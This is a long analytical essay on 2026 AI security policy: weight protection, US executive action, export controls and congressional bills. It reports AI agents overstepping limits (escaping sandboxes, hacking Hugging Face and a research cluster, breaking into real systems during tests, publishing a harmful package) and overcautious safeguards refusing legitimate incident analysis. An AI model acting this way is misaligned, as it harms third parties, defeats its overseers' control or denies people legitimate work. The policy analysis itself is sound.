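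Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They exploited previously unknown flaws in software connected to the sandboxes, reached the internet and left messages for one another, none of which OpenAI had intended. They then looked for answers to copy. Of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the incident, 93 percent were among the 198 that no model had solved. The search led them to Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers. From 13 to 19 July, agents also moved through OpenAI's network and took full control of a research cluster. They gained nothing from this, since many already had the hidden text and had wrongly concluded that the grader would demand more.

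OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't realise what the messages meant, so OpenAI rebuilt the affected software and resumed testing. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the incident.

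When OpenAI (2026) first admitted its part on 21 July, it described a "highly isolated environment" and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The missed warnings appeared in the fuller account five weeks later. The difference is a good reason to have outsiders investigate such cases, even though a company may know less at first. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, independently reviewed the models' behaviour in this case.

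OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the break-in.

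The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself otherwise and published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic is rightly cautious about this apparent improvement, because three accidents in three different settings are a poor basis for comparing models.

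A spot check could easily have missed the problem. If Anthropic had examined 1,000 of the runs at random, it would have had about a 4 percent chance of picking at least one of the six. Before July, it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An outside auditor who relied on samples would have had the same difficulty.

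In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). By the end of August it blamed both, and said Claude had shown motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later view seems better supported, because an open connection explains how Claude reached real systems but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking one it recognised as real.

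The developers were responsible in both cases, though Irregular shared some of the blame for Anthropic's. They had chosen to run very capable models without the usual safeguards, in environments less well sealed than they believed. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. OpenAI had also paused a different unreleased model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

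A standard for weights might have helped at OpenAI, but only indirectly. The higher security levels call for isolated networks and strict limits on outgoing data, and either could have made it harder for the agents to get out. But a company could meet the standard by guarding the machines that store the weights and neglecting the machines where its agents work. At Anthropic, the standard would have made no difference, even if the weights had been at SL5. Claude acted through Irregular's test environment, where someone had left the internet connection open, and Anthropic says its own security "was not a contributing factor".

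Both companies have since tightened their controls. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests, and Anthropic wants its partners to seal and check every test environment before testing starts. In Congress, two representatives introduced a bill on emergency shutdowns within two days of OpenAI's admission, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A mandatory security standard could reasonably include rules on testing, since a test without safeguards may be the most dangerous thing a company does with a model before release.

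### How well companies can police their customers

Nobody set out to attack Hugging Face, so the July incidents weren't misuse in the ordinary sense. They matter for misuse because someone who did want to attack a company could presumably have done at least as much damage with the same models. The main safeguard against that is the developer's control over who uses the models and how.

A company that keeps its weights private can refuse dangerous requests, monitor its customers' use and close their accounts. There is some evidence that these controls work. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did in the July cases. These are the companies' own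 findings, and they concern models that went too far by themselves, which is an easier test than a determined person who rewords a request until it gets through.

The distillation campaigns show that determined customers can get around access restrictions. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, yet one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that a committee found Chinese users kept their access through resellers and foreign intermediaries even after American companies tightened their rules.

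Distillers are also easier to spot than many other wrongdoers, because they need millions of answers and tend to ask similar questions. Someone who wants help with a single attack might need only a few dozen answers. The company can't find that person by looking for unusual volume, so it has to judge what each request is for.

Companies also often block legitimate requests. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, it first sent its records to commercial frontier models. Their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from a criminal planning one. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, one of the six companies that the US agencies later accused, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Stricter refusals would hinder some attackers, but would also push more defenders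 towards models that nobody monitors.

The usual solution is to give vetted users a less restricted model, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face after the attack. This is sensible, but it recreates the problem with Mythos, since each new trusted organisation adds employees and contractors who might let somebody else in. A company therefore has to choose between helping more defenders and keeping the group small enough to supervise.

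Securing the weights still matters, because a thief would escape refusals, monitoring and bans all at once. Strong security is best thought of as a necessary condition for controlling misuse, and the company still has to use those controls.

### How much time strong security buys

Controls on a closed model also lose much of their value once anyone can download an equally capable one. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, tied on release with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's ranking of text models and beat the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Opus 4.8 had been at the frontier only weeks before. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 noted that K3 came third on an independent index, behind Fable 5 and Sol.

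The gap between open-weight and closed models has been shrinking. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that with each generation, open models take half as long to match the first closed model of that generation. If the delay were eight months now and the pattern continued, it would be one month after three more generations. That is a large extrapolation from a few cases, and SemiAnalysis warns that benchmarks don't fully measure what models can do. A model can please users with its web design and still be much worse at finding flaws in software.

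Public rankings also understate the lead, because a company finishes a model before it sells it. Anthropic was training Mythos Preview in February and gave it to partners in April. Someone who stole it the day it was announced would have had it for more than three months before K3 appeared, and K3 may not be as useful for attacks.

For any one model, the time that better security buys is roughly

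time bought = the smaller of (extra time the thief needs) and (time until an equivalent model is freely available).

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and an open-weight model matches it in October. With poor security, a thief could take the weights in January and have a nine-month lead over people who waited for the open-weight model. Security that kept the thief out until May would shorten that lead by four months, and security that lasted until October would eliminate it. Protecting the model for longer would do nothing more to prevent misuse. But the developer will probably have a better model by October, so it can't relax its security.

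A mandatory standard can achieve only so much, because even perfect security can't keep a dangerous ability scarce for longer than it takes others to develop it, and some of them may publish their weights. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argues that even if American companies pull ahead again, China could quickly close the gap. OpenAI has an interest in keeping its lead, yet it expects that many outside models, including open ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities" to those behind the Hugging Face attack.

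A sceptic might conclude that SL4 or SL5 would be an enormous expense for the sake of a few months. But a few months can be very useful to people who are repairing software. Mozilla used an early version of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Each repair that users install before attackers get a similar model is a flaw that those attackers can't exploit. If defenders could fix 10 percent of the remaining flaws each month, a three-month lead would let them fix

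1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent,

and a six-month lead would let them fix

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47 percent.

The first months are the most productive, so even a short lead would capture a good part of the benefit.

A lead also lets a developer discover a problem while it can still withdraw the model. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype. OpenAI deactivated it, encrypted it and restricted access. If its weights had been stolen in June, or if a company had released a similar model openly, nobody could have withdrawn the model, and the same behaviour might have appeared in many places at once. If AI progress keeps speeding up, a three-month lead will mean a larger difference in ability than it does today.

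The head start helps much less if the people who need it can't use it. Many small organisations install updates late or never, and anyone running an old copy of Firefox is still exposed to a flaw that Mozilla has since fixed. Developers also decide who gets early access, and they can't always tell who will need it. Hugging Face hosts a large share of the world's open models, but OpenAI admitted the company to its programme for trusted defenders only after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

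## How the US government took control of releases without a statute

Developers used to decide who got early access to their best models. In June 2026 the US government began to take part in that decision. President Trump had promised not to burden the industry with regulation, and the order he signed that month asked companies only for voluntary cooperation. By the end of the month, his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of one of its own, although Congress had passed no law on when a company may release an AI model.

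### Executive Order 14409

The order was a response to Mythos Preview, whose ability to find software flaws had alarmed officials in April, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back AI Executive Order Setting 30-Day Voluntary Safety Review*. Trump planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, saying he didn't like "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The unsigned draft had given the government 90 days to review a model, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, but the version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30.

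Suppose Fenwick, the invented developer with $2 billion in revenue, has nearly finished a model. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), it can ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model". Officials assess the model's hacking ability with a classified test, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether that ability exceeds a threshold. If it does, Fenwick can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which Fenwick and the government choose together. If the partners were to get the model on 1 September, officials could have it from 2 August. A public release would presumably come later.

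Fenwick can decline all of this. The order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that clause limits only what officials can do under that section. Another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law, including the power to control exports.

In the order, the administration credits America's lead in AI to its industry and rejects "overly burdensome regulation", but also acknowledges that advanced models raise new national security concerns. Trump had told reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". A voluntary scheme limited to hacking ability was a reasonable compromise between protecting the industry's lead and addressing the security concerns. But it would miss a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon,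 and it doesn't require companies to protect their models' weights.

The government's access could increase the risk of theft. The order calls for cybersecurity and insider-risk protections on that access, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency, the NSA, has the final say rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any civilian regulator, so the choice makes technical sense. The drawback is secrecy. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified benchmarking with the EU's published criteria. Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, since developers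 could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on them. But if the threshold is secret too, a company can't work out in advance whether its model is covered.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter applying export controls to both models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the result a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable.

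The ban reached people inside the United States because of a long-standing US rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country. If an American company shows the technology to a German engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, it has exported it to Germany. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign under the rule. The letter therefore affected Anthropic's foreign staff, who might have been working on the models.

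Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide, so Americans lost access too. This was presumably the only quick way to comply, because a company that sells access over the internet usually doesn't know its customers' nationalities. The department granted a partial exemption on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing them.

Export controls rest on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but it has no rules on when a company may release an AI model to the public. The Act suited the administration because the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule for everyone. It is unclear whether the law covers people who only use a model. The department has traditionally treated the use of software on someone else's server as a service and not as an export,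 so Anthropic might have had grounds to challenge the controls in court. But the controls lasted 18 days, which would have given a court little time to decide.

Nationality is also a crude way to identify dangerous users. The ban covered a British hospital that wanted to repair its software, but an American criminal could have kept using the models if Anthropic had been able to separate American users from foreign ones. The ban did not make the weights harder to steal.

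### How a request becomes a licence

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. It added that it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In this case OpenAI agreed to a government request, apparently without an export-control letter.

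A request like this can work much like a licence if refusing is risky enough. Suppose a limited release would cost Fenwick $20 million in lost sales. A forced withdrawal of all its models for 19 days would cost it about $5.5 million a day, or $104 million. Fenwick does better by agreeing when

$20 million < (chance that refusing leads to a withdrawal) × $104 million,

which is true whenever that chance is above about 19 percent. After what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, a cautious company could easily have put the chance higher than that.

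Commentators on both sides of American politics, who otherwise disagree about regulation, have described the result in similar terms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day, argued that the order had really created an involuntary approval system, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only". In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, also used the phrase "de facto licensing".

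The description seems right for those two cases, though they are only two. A normal licensing system also has published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. That may be closer to what happened in June.

An early article in Just Security underestimated this possibility. It argued that the president could not lawfully require permits without an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly stop him if he tried. The legal point is sound, but the administration had an existing statute to use against Anthropic, and because OpenAI agreed, there was no order for a court to strike down.

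### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to write the framework for voluntary cooperation. They finished it by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

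Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and later sued, as Allen explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

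The government's letter of 30 October listed 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one was the framework itself, a seven-page document. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal discussions. Another record was a 24 May draft of an executive order on AI security, which apparently discussed the government's legal authority. Protect Democracy had also asked which companies were trusted partners.

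Some of this secrecy is hard to justify on security grounds. A list of the tests could help an attacker or a developer who wanted to cheat, but explaining the government's legal authority or publishing the general criteria for becoming a trusted partner would help neither.

The secrecy also affects other countries. Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, American companies could lose Britain's AI Security Institute as an outside tester. The institute has already found a serious problem with Mythos 5.

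### The SI Force and its December deadline

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported that Trump had not said what powers it would have.

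The SI Force's legal authority over companies is still unclear. It adopted a charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). But Congress has not created it by statute, and the administration does not appear to have published an order giving it authority over companies. A self-adopted charter can organise the SI Force's work but can't give it the power to fine a company or block a release. The SI Force seems to be a committee of officials who can make requests and, if a company refuses, ask agencies with legal powers to act.

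The SI Force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The SI Force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). California's law defines an incident narrowly and sets a low maximum fine, but companies can read both the definition and the maximum, which they can't do with the SI Force's rules.

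The auditor deadline comes from an accord that six companies signed in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord set out four commitments without dates. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies and the SI Force agreed on the dates, which Stan lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). By 31 December each company should

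- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models,
- hire an external auditor, and
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review whether it is complying.

These pledges are voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". They also set no date by which the auditors must finish. Fenwick could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the auditor saw nothing until spring. A company that already has outside evaluators might argue that it has already met the deadline. None of the commitments sets a level of protection for weights, and, as in Illinois, each company writes the standards that its auditor will check.

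The deadlines still have some value, because Illinois will not require audits until 2028 and Congress may never require them. If all six companies hire competent auditors, outsiders could learn something useful in 2027, depending on how much the auditors may see and publish.

### Speed and leverage against secrecy and favouritism

Throughout June, Anthropic and OpenAI still owned and ran their models and kept the weights, but the US government could now refuse a release. A government can therefore decide who may use a company's products without nationalising the company.

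The administration acted much faster than a legislature could. It signed the order within two months of Mythos Preview's announcement, and the Commerce Department intervened three days after Fable went on sale. New York's RAISE Act will take effect more than a year after the governor signed it. That difference would matter a great deal if a new model were helping attackers break into hospitals. The administration also had real leverage. Fenwick's $104 million loss from a 19-day withdrawal would be more than 100 times California's maximum fine for one violation, and about two and a half times its cap under SAFE-AI. It is harder to tell whether the withdrawal prevented any harm.

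The harm extended beyond the two companies. RANE warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. If Anthropic led open-weight models by about three months, the 19-day delay was equal to about a fifth of that lead. Defenders who relied on the models to repair software also lost that time.

The government also treated the two companies differently. Anthropic got a legally binding letter after its models were on sale, while OpenAI was able to negotiate before its release. There may have been a good reason, such as a difference in timing or in the models' abilities, but outsiders can't check without published criteria. They also can't check the choice of trusted partners, who may gain a commercial advantage over competitors that have to wait.

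Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials were not very frightened by Fable and were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over the company's wish to restrict military uses of Claude, and had tried to label it a supply chain risk. The article's suspicion was reasonable on 13 June, but OpenAI's limited release two weeks later weakens it somewhat, because it suggests that officials were also worried about other companies' capable models. The evidence still doesn't rule out a mixture of motives.

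A system like this is open to abuse, even if nobody abused it in June. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that when the government can block a company's revenue, it can extract concessions. The first might be a useful safety measure, and a later one might concern what a chatbot tells people about the president. The company would have commercial reasons to agree quietly, so the public might never find out. The institute fears that the US government could become like China's, which decides what AI products may tell its citizens. This is a small example of the danger of concentrating power over AI in the state.

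A company that objects has few ways to challenge the government. The order creates no rights enforceable in court. The export control statute exempts decisions made under it from the law companies normally use to challenge unreasonable agency decisions, although they can still bring constitutional claims. SAFE-AI would at least put a Senate-confirmed board over the regulator. By contrast, the administration recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

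Some critics would fix the order's framework rather than discard it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the framework is useful but should have been mandatory. Making it mandatory would require statutory licensing of the kind some bills in Congress propose. Anthropic itself has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, so the dispute is largely about how the government should do so.

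The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two smaller changes. The first is to have federally funded research centres, such as those at MITRE and MIT, assess models before the agencies decide. The paper objects that the NSA's director has a role both in setting the threshold and in deciding which models meet it, so no outsider with technical expertise can catch a mistake. The research centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. The second change is to have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

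Publishing the criteria would be easy and would make favouritism easier to spot. Having the research centres check decisions would solve less of the problem, because they work under contract to the defence agencies that make those decisions. They would be well placed to find technical errors but less likely to resist political pressure. Neither change would have helped Anthropic in June, because the Commerce Department acted under export law, not the order.

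## The bills before the US Congress in December 2026

The deadlines that the SI Force agreed with six AI companies on 3 December 2026 are not binding. In the same week, members of Congress published two bills that would give the government legal powers over frontier models, and a third bill was already circulating.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill, and is unrelated to RAND's SAFE-AI design. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Representative Lori Trahan had already revised her FRONTIER Act, which she introduced in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican.

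None of these bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then. Democrats will control the next Congress, but President Trump could veto whatever it passes.

### How the three bills compare

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the regulator can demand.

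| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two House Democrats and one House Republican | One Senate Democrat | One House Democrat |
| Safety standards | The government sets them | The regulator must approve each advanced model | No binding federal standards |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
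| When the government can step in | Before a company uses a model internally or releases it | Before release | When a model is dangerous |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Theft of model weights gets surprisingly little attention in the debate. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills on testing, release, liability and the pace of development, but don't mention protecting weights. Jacobs argues for her bill by pointing to companies whose models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems." The summer's incidents seem to have shifted lawmakers' attention from foreign spies to the companies' own models. A regulator with the power to set safety standards could presumably write one on weight security, but companies would have less room to dispute a security level named in the bill itself.

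### The SAFE AI Act

If the SAFE AI Act were fully in force when Fenwick, the invented developer, began training its next model, government evaluators would already be working inside the company. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also limit how fast Fenwick developed its models by requiring it to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into development, which presumably includes computing power.

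A limit on computing power would be easier to check than a limit on capabilities, but it would restrain progress less than it appears to. Say CAISI let Fenwick triple its training computation each year. If better methods kept halving the computation needed for a given level of performance every eight months, they would multiply the effect of each operation by

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

over a year. Fenwick's effective computation would then grow about 8.5 times, not three. A limit on capabilities avoids this problem, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, so Fenwick might discover that it had broken the rule only after training.

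CAISI could also require a company to keep a specified level of "meaningful human oversight". This power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems do all the work of building better AI systems. Hashim and colleagues consider this the most important part of the bill because no earlier bill had dealt directly with the pace of development. This provision is much narrower than the separate bill to ban superintelligence.

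Once Fenwick had trained the model, the evaluators would test it before Fenwick's own engineers could use it. The EU's code, by contrast, doesn't require a report until a model goes on the market. If the evaluators found the model would help a stranger break into hospital networks, the Commerce Secretary could block its release until Fenwick fixed the problem. Fenwick could also face civil penalties for breaking the rules, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

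Fenwick would remain responsible after release. If a customer set the model a harmless task and it broke into another company's database along the way, the victim could hold Fenwick liable, even though nobody had intended the break-in. This addresses the externality that makes companies spend too little on precautions. Recall the invented $300 million programme that lowers the chance of a disaster by ten percentage points, where the disaster would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. Suppose the disaster is now a model that escapes, and the company must pay a share *s* of other people's losses. The programme is worth buying when

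$300 million < 0.10 × ($1 billion + *s* × $9 billion),

which is true when *s* is above about 22 percent. Liability can therefore change a company's decision without making it pay for everything. But 22 percent of $9 billion is about $2 billion, Fenwick's entire revenue for a year. A company can't pay damages it doesn't have, so liability works best for accidents well short of a catastrophe.

It also does less about theft. If a criminal stole Fenwick's model and used it to attack a hospital, the attack would be deliberate, so a rule about a model's unintended actions might not make Fenwick pay.

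The bill's biggest weakness is how late most of it would take effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other provisions would wait 18 months. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, they would begin on 1 September 2028. AI can advance a lot in that time; OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5 eighteen months before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

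Some delay is reasonable, since CAISI would have to hire evaluators who understand frontier models and write standards for them to apply. Simple duties, such as registering and reporting incidents, don't seem to need as long a delay. Companies could start within weeks, and the government would learn something useful while it wrote the harder rules.

### The MONITOR Act

Schiff has favoured outside scrutiny of AI companies for some time. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions and supported a law requiring them at every company. His bill would have independent verification organisations carry out evaluations, and would also require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model.

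A licence requirement keeps a model off the market until officials finish reviewing it, while a power to block lets the model go on sale unless they find a problem in time. Licensing is safer if the regulator is slow or short of staff. But delays hurt the companies, and a regulator that gets the blame for every accident has little reason to hurry.

If Fenwick finishes a model on 1 March, the verifiers take 60 days and the regulator takes another 30, Fenwick can't sell the model until 30 May. That 90-day wait is nearly as long as the gap between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of the open-weight model Kimi K3. Unless Fenwick could give selected defenders early access, most defenders would lose nearly all of that head start.

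The delay also makes security more important. Fenwick's weights would be finished and worth stealing during those 90 days, and a release licence alone would not protect them. If the law controlled only release, Fenwick could also spend the 90 days using a system that nobody else could buy. A licensing law should therefore cover internal deployment and require strong protection of weights before it makes companies wait.

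Hashim and colleagues suggest that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Formalising it could matter a great deal to companies, because a statute can provide the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that Anthropic lacked in June.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Trahan and Obernolte published in June. LawAI, a legal research institute, says Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan agreed to work with him after Anthropic announced Mythos.

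The July version would help to close the gap in California's law on theft. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their removal from the company;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a planned test, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

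*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that only the second requires anyone to have suffered harm. Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the June draft. If a foreign intelligence service copied Fenwick's weights, Fenwick would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding out, even if nobody had been hurt.

The definition would still miss some of what happened in 2026. The first category might not cover the private chat group that got into Mythos, because the group reportedly used the model without reaching its weights. Distillation doesn't involve the weights either. OpenAI's escaped agents would probably count as a loss of control. If OpenAI had reported the first signs in late May within 72 hours, the government would have known more than a month before the agents got out again on 8 July. But a deadline only helps if a company's leaders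 recognise that they have an incident to report, and OpenAI's leaders didn't recognise that they had one.

The rest of the July version would apply to Fenwick in stages. Fenwick would join a public register of large developers, disclose its owners to the Commerce Department, and publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) explains that an outside party would then check the framework, in more or less depth depending on the developer's size. A "large" developer would need a third party with basic competence to certify that it follows its chosen framework. A "very large" one would need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safety practices are good enough.

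This difference would decide what happened to Fenwick's security plan, which is honest but protects the weights only against amateurs. If Fenwick were merely large, the certifier might well confirm that it was doing what it promised, as an auditor in Illinois would. If it were very large, the verifier could reject the plan. The July version also gave a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. If demanding enough, those requirements might have ruled out Fenwick's plan in either case. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

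The strongest power in the July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that these orders would also cover models that a company uses only internally. So if Fenwick lost control of a model it had never released, the government could order the company to stop, but only if someone told the government in time.

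### Should officials or private verifiers do the testing?

The SAFE AI Act uses government evaluators, while MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private organisations. Private verifiers can pay more and hire faster, and competition between them might produce better tests. A president who disliked a company also couldn't order them to fail it. But private verifiers would depend on a handful of clients. To guard against capture, the July version of FRONTIER required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the companies.

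In its August blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposed that the federal government set binding standards for every developer's framework and revise them regularly. Government examiners would check compliance at first. Accredited private verifiers would help later, once the market for them was robust enough to resist capture.

Starting with government examiners and adding private verifiers later seems the best order. The private verification industry barely exists, and AI companies would be in a strong position to shape it if they were its first customers. Government examiners would set a standard for competent inspection that private firms could then compete to meet. But the government would have to recruit scarce specialists quickly, on government salaries, and a badly staffed inspectorate might approve models it didn't understand.

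### Narrower proposals

In late July, days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, two House members proposed a "kill switch" bill. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Emergency powers like this depend on good security, because an order to switch off Fenwick's model would have no effect on a stolen copy in another country. So a government that wants to be able to stop a model has its own reason to insist that companies protect the weights.

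Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The Next Web reported that officials would have to prove the danger to a court.

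"Imminent" could be a difficult test to meet. Suppose evaluators think Fenwick's model has a 5 percent chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people within a year. The expected number of deaths is

0.05 × 10,000 = 500,

ten times the threshold. But no particular attack is about to happen, and Fenwick's lawyers would surely say so. Evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The companies could pay these evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

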